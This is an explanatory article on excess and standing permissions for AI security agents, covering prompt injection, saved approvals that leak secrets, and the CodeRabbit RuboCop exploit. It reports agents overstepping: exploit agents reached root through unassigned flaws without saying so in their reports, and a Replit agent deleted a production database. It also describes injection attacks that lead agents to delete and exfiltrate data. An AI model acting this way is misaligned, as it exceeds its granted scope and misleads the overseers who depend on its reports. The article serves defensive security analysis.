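# Tool misuse and standing permissions in AI vulnerability research

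## What AI vulnerability research tools can reach

Vulnerability research is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use, for example to read someone else's files or take control of a machine. Researchers have long done this by reading code and by using scanners, which check code or packages for known or likely flaws, and fuzzers, which run software on large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. In the last few years, companies have begun to hand much of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software around the model that turns its output into tool calls, such as opening a file or running a compiler, and contains the rules for which calls are allowed.

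To find real flaws, an AI agent has to fetch code, compile it, run it, make it crash and often propose a repair. These steps require access to repositories, machines, networks or accounts, which lets the agent do more harm than one that only reads code and comments on it. People tend to grant this access once, when they set the tool up, and then leave it in place. Access that stays in force between tasks, whether or not the current task needs it, is a standing permission. Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a tool it is allowed to call for an effect the owner did not intend, either because of an attacker's input or by the agent's own choice. The permissions behind a tool limit how much damage its misuse can do.

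### One job, from clone to report

Suppose a company keeps forty repositories, each containing a project's files and their history, on GitHub, a service that hosts source code. It wants an agent to look for flaws in one of them, a library that decodes image files. The agent first clones the repository, or copies it to the machine where the work will happen, which requires read access to that one repository for a few minutes. The agent usually gets this access through a token, a string that proves the right to use a service. The token's scope sets what the holder may do, and its lifetime sets for how long. Making a token for the whole organisation takes about as much effort as making one for a single repository, and it saves someone from having to make another when the agent moves on to a different library next month.

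Some tools need lasting read access because they check every new commit (recorded change) to a codebase, but this need does not by itself justify lasting write access. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that first analyses a full repository to build a threat model, an account of what an attacker might want from the software and where they could get in, and then watches for new changes. Its successor, Codex Security, scanned more than 30 million commits across 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*.

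The agent next builds the library, using a compiler to turn the source code into a runnable program. It needs the compiler, the other packages that the library depends on, and somewhere to put the result. A project's build scripts can run arbitrary code, so it is safer to build on a disposable machine with little on it to steal than on a developer's laptop, which may hold saved passwords and keys to a dozen services.

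A library only runs when another program calls it, so the agent writes a test harness for the fuzzer, here perhaps twenty lines of code that take a block of bytes and pass it to the image decoder. The fuzzer runs the harness millions of times, changing the bytes each time and keeping the inputs that reach code no earlier input reached. When the decoder crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. None of this requires internet access or anything outside a scratch copy of the project.

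Models can now make some of the judgements about where to attach a fuzzing harness. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits found that, with limited guidance, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a model for security work, made useful choices about which builds and entry points to probe. The setup took less than a day, while Trail of Bits would have expected it to take several weeks by hand. This complicates permissions, because nobody can list in advance exactly what such a system will need to open. Aardvark reads code and writes and runs its own tests instead of relying on fuzzing, but it needs much the same access because it still has to execute the project's code.

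Triage means working out which crashes are real, which are duplicates and which matter, and it has become a slow step. InfoQ (2026) reported that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, was holding back several hundred crashes from the Linux kernel's maintainers because he hadn't had time to validate them. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, has observed that models increasingly do this filtering themselves. A second pass tries to reproduce each crash, and the ones it can't reproduce often drop out before a person sees them. A triage agent needs the crash files and a clean virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), but it may be given access to the company's whole bug tracker, including the unpublished flaws of every other product.

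Last, the agent writes a patch and a report. Proposing a change takes less authority than making one. On GitHub, a contributor can propose a change to a public repository through a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or refuses. Reporting a flaw requires only permission to send one private message. Large companies want more from this stage. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal system, the "Defense Factory", that finds a verified owner for every flaw and retests each fix after deployment. This presumably requires access to staff records and live systems, well beyond the repository where the job began, and OpenAI's description includes monitoring the agents for this reason.

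The table sets the steps side by side. Its right-hand column lists common shortcuts, which careful teams avoid.

| Step | Access the step needs | Broader access often given instead |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the repository | Read access to one repository, for minutes | A token that can read and write every repository in the organisation |
| Build it | A disposable machine, a compiler, downloads from a package registry | A developer's laptop or a shared build server, with saved passwords and keys |
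| Write a test harness | Write access to a scratch copy | Write access to the original repository |
| Fuzz | Processor time, memory and a folder for crashing inputs; no network | The build machine again, with an open internet connection |
| Triage crashes | The crash files and a clean virtual machine | The whole bug tracker, including unpublished flaws in other products |
| Write a patch | Permission to propose a change to one repository | Permission to change the main branch directly, or to publish releases |
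| Report | Permission to file one private report | A staff member's email or tracker account |

### OpenAI's Linux pipeline

In November 2026, OpenAI described a very large job of this kind on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones, supercomputers and much of the cloud. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in API charges (the fees for calling the model from other software). Each flaw allows local privilege escalation, which means that someone with an ordinary account on the machine can become root, the account that controls everything. All the numbers are the company's own.

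Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes each stage of the run. Scouting agents selected the security-relevant kernel code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines, or roughly 3 million. Analyst agents read that code and found 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours. Triage agents tried to trigger each candidate in isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in 30 hours. Other agents turned the most promising ones into 1,169 working root exploits. Many exploited the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per vulnerability.

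The Indian Express (2026) wrote that the pipeline had "validated and patched" 948 flaws, but generating a patch doesn't fix anyone's computer. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the flaws had patches in the main kernel and another 43 had patches in staging. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists 588 of the flaws as previously unknown. Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers, who decide what goes in. The pipeline could therefore produce hundreds of ways to take over a Linux machine but had no authority to change the official source, which is a sensible place to withhold access.

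The triage stage alone got through about 77 candidates an hour, each requiring an unknown number of commands. Nobody can approve tool calls by hand at that pace, so the rules have to be in place before the run starts and hold until it ends. The output is also far more sensitive than the kernel's source code, which anyone can download. It is a folder of working exploits for flaws that most machines still have, and every agent, account or employee with permission to read that folder gives attackers a possible way in.

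### Granted minus needed

The usual rule for how much access a program should have is the principle of least privilege, which dates from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program should have only the access its current job requires. Their main argument was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, which applies even when there is no attacker. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone does misuse a privilege.

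It is easy to put this in symbols. Let G be the set of permissions granted for a task, and N the set that the task needs. The excess privilege is then

E = G \ N,

the permissions that are in G and not in N. Least privilege asks for E to be empty while N stays inside G, because a task with too little access fails.

In the earlier example of the company with forty repositories, a permission can be treated as a pair of an action and a repository. The company gives its agent a token that can read and write to all of them, so G has 2 × 40 = 80 members. Cloning the image library requires only (read, image library), so N has one member and E has 79. If the agent later needs write access to the same repository to submit its patch, N grows to two and E falls to 78.

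The excess grows when permissions outlast the job. Suppose the job takes 2 days and the token lasts 90. If a permission-day is one permission held for one day, the company granted 80 × 90 = 7,200 permission-days, and the job needed at most 2 × 2 = 4. Most of the other 7,196 fall after the job is over, and these make the permission a standing one.

The count is crude, because permission to publish a new release of one popular library may be worth more to an attacker than permission to read the other thirty-nine. A small E is therefore not necessarily safe. N is also hard to know beforehand, as with the system that picks its own entry points. People understandably err towards making G too large, since a G that is too small stops the job with an error within minutes, while one that is too large may cause no problem for years.

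An empty E doesn't rule out misuse either, since an agent that needs to submit patches can submit a bad one. Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but it isn't evidence of how the agent will use the permissions it has.

If an agent is good at breaking into things, G may be larger in practice than on paper. In remarks quoted by Help Net Security, OpenAI warned that, for the near and medium term, an ordinary account on a machine without the latest patches should be treated as equivalent to root for a well-resourced attacker. The same seems to apply to a vulnerability agent that a team has confined to an ordinary Linux account. If the agent can escalate its privileges, the account's settings no longer describe what it can reach. OpenAI advises using several layers of protection, including sandboxes, which restrict the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach.

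### Confused deputies and injected instructions

Which permissions a program has matters, but so does whose wishes it is carrying out when it uses them. The classic account is Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept its usage statistics, which also held the system's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

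That user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to mark a particular write as using the user's authority rather than its own. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to act on their behalf. To prevent this, Hardy proposed that the user pass the program the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so that a user without the right could not pass it on.

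A vulnerability agent is a very good deputy, but prompt injection makes it much easier to confuse. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) is a set of slides from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks. It presents the standard division into direct injection, where the attacker's text overrides the system owner's instructions, and indirect injection, where the text arrives through an outside source. Nearly everything an agent reads when auditing software is an outside source, including code comments, documentation, bug reports, file names, test data, build errors and the output of other scanners.

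The model receives its owner's instructions and the repository's contents as one stretch of text. A scaffold can label the parts, but whether the model follows the labels depends on its training, which doesn't guarantee that it will. A programmer could fix Hardy's problem in the compiler, but a language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. The attacker also needs less access. The user in Hardy's case had an account on the machine, while on a public project a stranger may only have to file a bug report.

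### How GitHub grants access

Many of the known cases took place on GitHub, and it's hard to follow them without a handful of GitHub's own terms.

A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs when a repository changes. A text file in the repository lists the commands to run and the event that triggers them. The job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub supplies a fresh runner for each job, but companies can also use their own machines, which may keep files from one job to the next. Workflows often have to log in somewhere, for instance to publish a package, so the owner stores a password or key as a secret. GitHub encrypts secrets and passes them to the workflows that refer to them. Any program that the workflow then gives a secret to can read it, which can include a scanner meant only to examine the code.

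GitHub grants access through several kinds of credential. A personal access token lets software act as a particular person. The older "classic" kind can reach every repository that the person can reach, within the token's scope, while the newer fine-grained kind can be limited to particular repositories and actions. A GitHub App is a separate identity for a piece of software. An organisation installs the App, chooses which repositories it covers and approves its permissions. The App then uses a private key to obtain tokens that expire after an hour. This is mostly an improvement, but the private key doesn't expire, and whoever holds it can keep making tokens for every organisation that has installed the App. GitHub also creates a token for each workflow job, which stops working when the job ends.

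The last term is "trigger", meaning the event that starts a workflow. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and send their changes back as a pull request. If the workflow uses the trigger `pull_request`, GitHub by default gives runs from a public fork a read-only token and withholds the repository's other secrets. With `pull_request_target`, the workflow runs with the target repository's rights, which can include its secrets and a token with write access.

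GitHub intended `pull_request_target` for chores like labeling pull requests from outsiders, and by default it doesn't run their code. It becomes dangerous when someone adds a step that fetches the proposed code and builds or tests it, because that code then runs with access to the project's keys. An AI reviewer can be exposed to prompt injection even if it only reads the proposed code.

### Three causes of misuse

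Tool misuse can happen because hostile input steers the agent, because someone has compromised one of its tools, or because the agent oversteps without an attacker involved. These causes need different defences. Screening what the agent reads may stop a planted instruction, but it doesn't protect against a scanner whose latest version contains malicious code. That scanner runs with whatever access the agent's machine or workflow gives it, so it can do damage even if the agent behaves perfectly. Checking the scanner's origin doesn't stop an agent from overstepping on its own. Reducing the access available to the agent and its tools helps in all three cases, though it doesn't fully prevent any of them.

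OpenAI's Linux work contains a mild example of overstepping. In an early run, the exploit agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different, unknown flaw from the one assigned. This may not have been deliberate, since an agent testing one part of the kernel can accidentally trigger a bug in another. However, the agents' own reports didn't reveal that these exploits fell outside the assignment. OpenAI tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended bug.

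The company also tries to train the tendency away. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published the day after the Linux results, introduces a model that is supposed to stay "within the scope that researchers set". Business Today reported that the model kept within bounds 99.93% of the time on ExploitGym Honeypot, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Cyber. (A honeypot is a decoy left out to see who touches it.) At those rates, a batch of 2,308 tasks would see about 127 oversteps with the older model and about 2 with the newer one, though it is far from certain that the rates would carry over to real work. Whether 2 is good enough depends on what the agents in those tasks could reach.

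The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners, divides the subject differently. ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers agents that use legitimate tools in harmful ways. ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers agents that end up with more authority than they should have, through stored credentials, inherited roles or careless delegation. ASI02 describes what happened to the tool and ASI03 describes the authority behind it, rather than the cause, and one incident can easily be both. Of the causes, hostile input is closest to ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack), compromised tools to ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities), and overstepping to ASI10 (Rogue Agents).

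The fit isn't exact. In the slides, which label the one-page summary of the list "Release Candidate", Sotiropoulos also counts compromised agents as rogue, though his example is an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. In his example for ASI04, an attacker gets a GitHub tool to return text that suggests further actions, and the agent takes the text as guidance. That example could equally be classed as hostile input.

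His example for ASI02 is a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as one to clean out old items and send a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then emails the affected data to an outside address. The agent has permission for every step. If the job requires deleting and emailing, E is empty and the attack still works.

The ASI03 example shows the opposite situation. A coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that coordinates tasks and should have little authority. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and it uses the leaked token to make a private repository public or delete it. Like Hardy's compiler, the coordinating agent misuses authority it holds, but this authority was never part of its job, so the token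 was in its G but not in its N.

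## How one-time approvals and stored secrets become standing access

The company with forty repositories chose a broad token because it saved someone a little work. Access can also build up without anyone choosing it. A developer approves a command to get past a prompt, and the approval stays on disk, along with any password in the command. The best data on how often this happens is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a study of the files where Claude Code saves users' approvals. It had found more than 100,000 of these files on public GitHub.

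### What "don't ask again" saves

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs, move files or contact other machines. The developer can allow a command once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, a guide from GitLab, another company that hosts source code, the second option saves the exact command to a settings file in the project folder, and Claude Code runs it without asking in future. Any password or token in the command is saved there too, in plain text.

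The scaffold does this whichever model runs inside it. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro got the same result with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so a more capable model wouldn't fix the problem by itself.

Suppose the company runs its search for flaws through Claude Code. To build the image library, the agent has to download a package from a private registry, using a command that includes a token. The developer, who has already answered a dozen prompts that morning, picks "don't ask again". Two days later the job is over, but Claude Code can still repeat that download unprompted, which is fairly harmless. The token is a bigger problem, because anyone who reads the file where the rule is saved can use the token for anything within its scope until somebody revokes it. Deleting the rule stops the unprompted downloads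 but doesn't revoke the token.

Menow's *Claude Code* explains that a saved approval can cover either one exact command or a pattern. A pattern might allow any command that runs the project's tests. Patterns usually leave the secret out, so Apiiro advises developers to approve them instead of literal commands. But while an exact rule adds one command to G, the set of permissions granted, a pattern adds every command that matches it, including ones the developer has never seen. The broader permission is probably worth granting for running tests, but not for a program that can send data anywhere. Apiiro also suggests keeping the secret in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to programs, and having the command refer to it by name, so that even an exact rule leaves the secret out.

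The files grow because few people remove old entries. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (Christian, 2026) describes what had accumulated in one developer's own file. Some of the credentials opened cloud services and admin panels on the internet and needed replacing immediately, while others worked only on a local network. The file was also syncing between machines, so each copy held the same passwords.

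### Why people stop reading the prompts

Writers on coding agents often cite Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes the figure as Anthropic's own data, and Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026) traces it to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which covers a setting in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user. Anthropic's write-up attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

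A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most of the commands are probably routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reader would approve those too. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a software blog, testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

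Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, since it published the numbers while making auto mode the default on several plans. The testers may also have had less at stake than developers working on their own machines. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because it compares people with people. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they do read when there is something substantial to judge.

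At an approval rate of 93%, a developer who answers 100 prompts rejects 7, so choosing "don't ask again" is a reasonable response. But people are most tempted to choose it late in a long session, when they are least likely to notice what a command contains. Unlike a careless one-time approval, a careless permanent one also removes the later prompts at which the developer might have noticed the mistake.

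### What Apiiro found on GitHub

Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of the local settings file and found 104,185 of them in 103,617 repositories. About one file in 93 (1,122 in total) held at least one real secret, and together these files held 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 keys for the database service Supabase. iTnews also lists 43 logins for public servers (some for the root account), 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

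The larger total in the headlines, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, comes from a wider search in which Apiiro also checked older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved transcripts of conversations with agents. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* attributes the larger number to "don't ask again", but 1,160 of those secrets, a little under half, came from the added sources. The totals overlap, so adding them would count many secrets twice.

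Most of the files belonged to individual developers, though 63 organisations were affected. A database vendor had exposed its own cloud key with management access, and a software agency had exposed a live token for the payments company Square. Another file held the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

Apiiro didn't test any of the credentials, which would have meant logging in to other people's systems. It classified them by format and context, so some may have expired before anyone could use them. One organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The search covered only public repositories on one site, so it missed the same kind of file on laptops and in private repositories, which outsiders can't count.

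In an earlier study, the security company Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 npm packages and found 428 that contained the settings file, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that someone who publishes an npm package can publish this file along with the code. In 30 of the packages, 33 files held live credentials, or about one file in 13, which is a much higher rate than Apiiro's. The companies may have used different criteria, or people who publish packages may type more tokens into commands.

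Claude helped publish many of the secrets on GitHub. In 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories (49%), it co-authored the commit that changed the file. The co-author credit doesn't show that Claude chose the file, since the developer may have told it to commit everything in the folder, but in either case neither Claude nor the developer kept the secret out.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and protecting credentials, reports that commits co-authored by Claude Code leak secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub commits overall. This comparison can't separate the agent's effect from that of the people and projects that use it. A beginner connecting a first app to a database might leak the password with or without Claude, and GitGuardian says that the human factor remains critical.

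### Why the safeguards missed them, and Anthropic's reply

When Claude Code creates the settings file, it also sets Git, the program that records a project's changes, to ignore that file. It adds the file's name to the developer's personal ignore list, which stays on that computer, and not to the list inside the project. A copy of the project on another machine therefore isn't protected. According to Apiiro, the protection also fails if the developer has already committed the file or later turns an ordinary folder into a repository.

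Secret scanners, which search code for passwords and keys, should be the next safeguard. Apiiro ran two widely used ones on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. These figures imply that the scanners together flagged 907 files, with only 300 flagged by both. A team using only one scanner would have missed between two-fifths and half of the files.

Scanners mostly look for recognisable key formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. A database password can be any word, so when a developer types one into a command, it looks like ordinary text to a pattern-matching program. Cybernews quotes Apiiro's finding that both scanners mostly let such passwords through. A language model reading the same line can probably work out from the rest of the command which word is the password. If so, an attacker's agent could find more secrets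 in these files than the scanner results might suggest.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that nobody should check this file into source control. He said Claude Code sets the file to be ignored when creating it, so the exposed copies must have been created and committed by hand. This explanation seems too narrow, because Apiiro describes gaps in the ignore list and Claude took part in many of the commits.

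Cherny also said that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands because good tools for that already exist, and that his team would prototype some basic secret scanning. He recommended auto mode over permission rules. Anthropic's documentation says terminal sessions start in auto mode, which gives users less reason to save approvals. But when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen in auto mode, Cherny replied, "Yeah good catch." Users had been reporting the problem to Anthropic since August 2025, more than a year before Apiiro's study.

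The file is a risk even if nobody publishes it. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages and ran TruffleHog on its victims' files to collect their credentials. UpGuard, another security company, has warned that worms could also exploit the permissions in Claude's settings files to spread between developers.

Code hosts can block the file by name. GitLab, for example, has a rule that rejects attempts to add the file, but it doesn't check changes to a copy the project already tracks. If an administrator sets the rule for a group of projects, it applies only to projects created afterwards, and someone has to set it separately on existing ones.

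### What an agent finds in a repository's history

Git keeps each commit as a snapshot of the project. If a developer commits a password on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, Monday's snapshot still contains it, as does any copy someone made in between. Apiiro therefore tells developers to first replace every credential the settings file has ever held, then clean up the repository.

The history also affects how much access an agent really has. If the image library's history contains a working registry token, an agent with read access to that one repository can also get whatever the token opens. The agent's account settings would still list a single permission, so E, the excess, would look empty.

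GitGuardian tested how readily an agent finds such secrets. It used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The operator gives ARTEX a goal, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. GitGuardian chose a version without a secrets scanner and pointed it at a simulated GitHub repository with nine credentials planted in configuration files, the commit history and side branches (parallel versions of the project). Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

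*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, written by GitGuardian and published by Help Net Security, reports that the agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated, even when the prompt never mentioned credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, using ordinary developer tools for reading a project's history. It also recovered a planted key that had been removed after a single commit.

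GitGuardian makes money when companies worry about leaked credentials, so it had a reason to run and publicise this test. Its result also covers only the runs in which the agent investigated, not all attempts. Still, the central finding is easy to believe, because searching old commits for passwords takes more patience than skill.

The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the experiment measures whether it can find credentials, not whether it can break in with them. Finding them is often part of a vulnerability agent's job, since a live key in a public repository is a serious flaw that its owner would want to know about. Logging in with the key to see what it opens would be tool misuse unless the owner had agreed to it. Only the model's refusal kept the agent from trying this in the test, and an attacker can look for a model that won't refuse.

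Such agents have many exposed secrets to find. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. In January 2026, it retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Many of the jobs those credentials were created for must have ended long ago.

### Five minutes to a key vault

In early November 2026, Microsoft disclosed an intrusion in which an agent searched public GitHub and found a leaked client secret, in effect a password that an application uses to identify itself. The agent used the secret to sign in to a Microsoft cloud account as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service where organisations store the passwords and keys that their applications need. Some of its first requests to the vault failed, but the agent corrected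 them in about 28 seconds without human help.

The accounts differ on whether the attacker used ARTEX, so that attribution is uncertain. GitGuardian describes the intrusion as part of a campaign built on ARTEX, and Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) also attributes it to ARTEX. But Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed the five-minute case to agentic software in general and didn't name ARTEX. The credential gave the same access whichever framework the attacker used.

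The application may well have needed the vault for its work. If so, it had no excess privilege, and trimming its permissions would not have prevented the theft. The theft was possible because the secret was a standing permission and someone had left it in public. The exposure was worse because the vault held more credentials, each granting its own access.

Neither GitGuardian nor Help Net Security connects this secret to a Claude Code settings file, and Apiiro didn't establish that anyone had exploited the credentials it counted. The evidence for a path from a saved approval to an intrusion consists of three separate findings: developers have published working credentials in such files, agents can find credentials in repositories without a specialised scanner, and at least one agent has used a credential from public GitHub to reach a vault.

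Searching public code for secrets is an old technique, as Microsoft acknowledges in remarks reported by *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. Agents mainly add speed and scale. The same article describes a case at the security company Barracuda that began with an unused cloud key. The attack moved through other systems and tokens and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. The article also reports Amazon's account of an ARTEX campaign in which attackers used stolen AI model keys to fund the search for more credentials. AI model keys were among the most common secrets in Apiiro's study.

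Defenders have some chance of noticing these attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), ARTEX stands out in logs because it sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and by default does nothing to hide its activity. GitGuardian is less optimistic about detecting the sign-in itself, since a login with a valid credential looks like normal application activity. Both are probably right, because an attack can start with an ordinary-looking login and still produce unusual activity afterwards. But someone has to spot that activity and revoke the credential within minutes. A team that replaces leaked keys in a weekly maintenance window would be far too late, and even a token with a one-hour lifetime would have lasted long enough for the five-minute intrusion.

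## The CodeRabbit flaw: a code checker with access to a million repositories

In January 2025, Nils Amiet, a researcher at the security company Kudelski Security, obtained a key from a private production server by submitting code for review. The server belonged to CodeRabbit, whose AI tool reads a project's pull requests and comments on them. The key was far more powerful than those in Apiiro's study, which developers had published by accident. Kudelski published the details in August 2025, about seven months after CodeRabbit had fixed the flaw.

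*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes CodeRabbit as the most installed AI-assisted app on GitHub's marketplace. Once a project's owner installs it, CodeRabbit reviews every new or updated pull request, using a language model and ordinary scanners that it runs on the changed files. It supported dozens of these scanners in January 2025, and CodeRabbit listed 59 in November 2026.

### A settings file that loads code

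One of these scanners is RuboCop, which checks programs written in Ruby for errors and poor style. Teams disagree about what counts as poor style, so RuboCop reads a configuration file from the project to see which rules to apply. The file can also name extensions, which are themselves Ruby programs, and RuboCop then loads and runs them.

This is reasonable on a developer's own laptop, where the person running RuboCop usually trusts the project already. On a hosted service, the company runs RuboCop on its own machine with a configuration file written by a stranger. Accepting that file can mean running the stranger's program. This is easier to forget than with a build script, because the file looks like a list of preferences.

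Amiet signed up for a free trial and installed CodeRabbit on his own private repository. He opened a pull request that contained a configuration file and a small extension. CodeRabbit found the file and passed it to RuboCop, which ran the extension. CodeRabbit had a sandbox for its scanners, but RuboCop was running outside it, on the production server, with access to the service's environment variables. Amiet's extension read those variables and sent them to a machine he controlled.

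Apiiro recommends environment variables for keeping secrets out of saved commands, and they work for that, but any program that inherits the environment can read them. CodeRabbit's environment variables included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the address and password of its database, a GitLab token, an encryption password and the private key of its GitHub App. Amiet could also have run whatever he liked on the server, but he stopped after listing a few directories and reading a couple of files because he didn't want to disrupt a live service.

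CodeRabbit's language model reviewed the pull request as usual and posted a comment warning that the code posed a critical security risk, while the service ran that same code. The attack didn't depend on fooling the model, so a more careful model would not have prevented it. Nobody had tampered with RuboCop either, and it ran as configured. RuboCop was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because a user with rights to one repository got it to run code with the authority of the whole service.

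### What a review comment needs

The table sets the permissions that Amiet found on CodeRabbit's App against the job of reading a proposed change and posting a review.

| Permission | What it allows | Needed to post a review? |
|---|---|---|
| Contents: write | Change code and replace the files in a release | No, read access is enough |
| Pull requests: write | Post reviews and comments on proposed changes | Yes |
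| Issues: write | Open and edit entries in the project's issue tracker | No |
| Commit statuses: write | Attach a result, such as pass or fail, to a commit | No, though it is useful for showing a review's progress |
| Actions, checks, discussions, members and metadata: read | Look at workflow runs, test results, conversations and membership | Only metadata, which every GitHub App must request |

According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, creating a review requires only write access to pull requests. The reviewer also has to read the code, so N, the set of permissions the task needs, includes read access to contents. Write access to contents is by far the most dangerous item on the list. Someone who has it can push commits to a project or replace the program users download from its official page with malware.

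CodeRabbit defends the broader list of permissions on the grounds that its product does more than review code. Its setup guide, *GitHub*, lists code review, issue management and generating pull requests as the reasons for write access. An agent does need write access to save a fix to a repository, but a customer who only wants comments must also grant the permissions for the other features, and these stay in force even if nobody uses them.

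Vendors of other review tools have room to choose how much access they request. AccessLint, which checks pull requests for accessibility problems, asks only to read a repository's contents. Crocodile's *GitHub Permissions* explains that this small code-review product requests write access because GitHub requires it for marking a comment thread as resolved. If that is right, some of the excess access comes from how GitHub divides up its permissions, and a vendor can't remove it without giving up a minor convenience. Most repository owners would probably do without that convenience if they understood the trade-off.

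In January 2025 the App lacked one important permission, write access to workflow files. GitHub requires this permission in addition to write access to a project's code, and rejects any push that changes a workflow without it. Amiet therefore couldn't have used the key to add a workflow that printed out a project's secrets. He could only have looked for projects whose existing workflows were vulnerable to a malicious commit.

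CodeRabbit has since asked for that permission too. The setup guide didn't list it in May 2026, but by November 2026 it listed write access to workflows and to checks, the test results that GitHub shows beside a pull request. CodeRabbit uses the workflow permission when a customer asks an agent to repair a failing job or write a new workflow. It acknowledges that an installation used only for reviews "never exercises this permission", so by its own description the permission is excess privilege for those customers. If the App's key leaked again, the barrier that Amiet ran into would be gone wherever owners had accepted the new permission.

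Owners of existing installations have to approve such additions. CodeRabbit's *Upgrading permissions* tells customers who see a permission warning, or find that a feature has stopped working, to review the request and then accept the new permissions in the App's settings. But someone who came to the page to clear a warning seems unlikely to ask whether their team will ever use the new feature. Unlike approval of a single command, this approval covers every repository in the installation.

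### One repository against 80,000 installations

Amiet's pull request involved one private repository, which he had created for the test, but the App's private key worked for every account that had installed CodeRabbit on GitHub. CodeRabbit had more than 80,000 installations. Each covered at least one repository, and some covered every repository in an organisation. An owner who chooses "All repositories" during setup also grants access to any repositories created later.

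If we count only the four write permissions and one repository per installation, G (the set of permissions granted) had at least 4 × 80,000 = 320,000 members. Posting Amiet's review required only one of them. RuboCop needed no GitHub permission, because it reads files and prints warnings.

The figure of 1 million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised how many the company had under review. Kudelski claimed in its headline to have had write access to all of them, but 1 million is probably too high for the GitHub key alone. Amiet notes that the total likely includes projects on GitLab and on customers' own servers, where a GitHub key wouldn't work. The environment also held a GitLab token, but he doesn't report testing what it gave access to. If all 1 million had been on GitHub, the average would have been about 12 or 13 per installation, which isn't implausible, so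 the true number could still be several hundred thousand.

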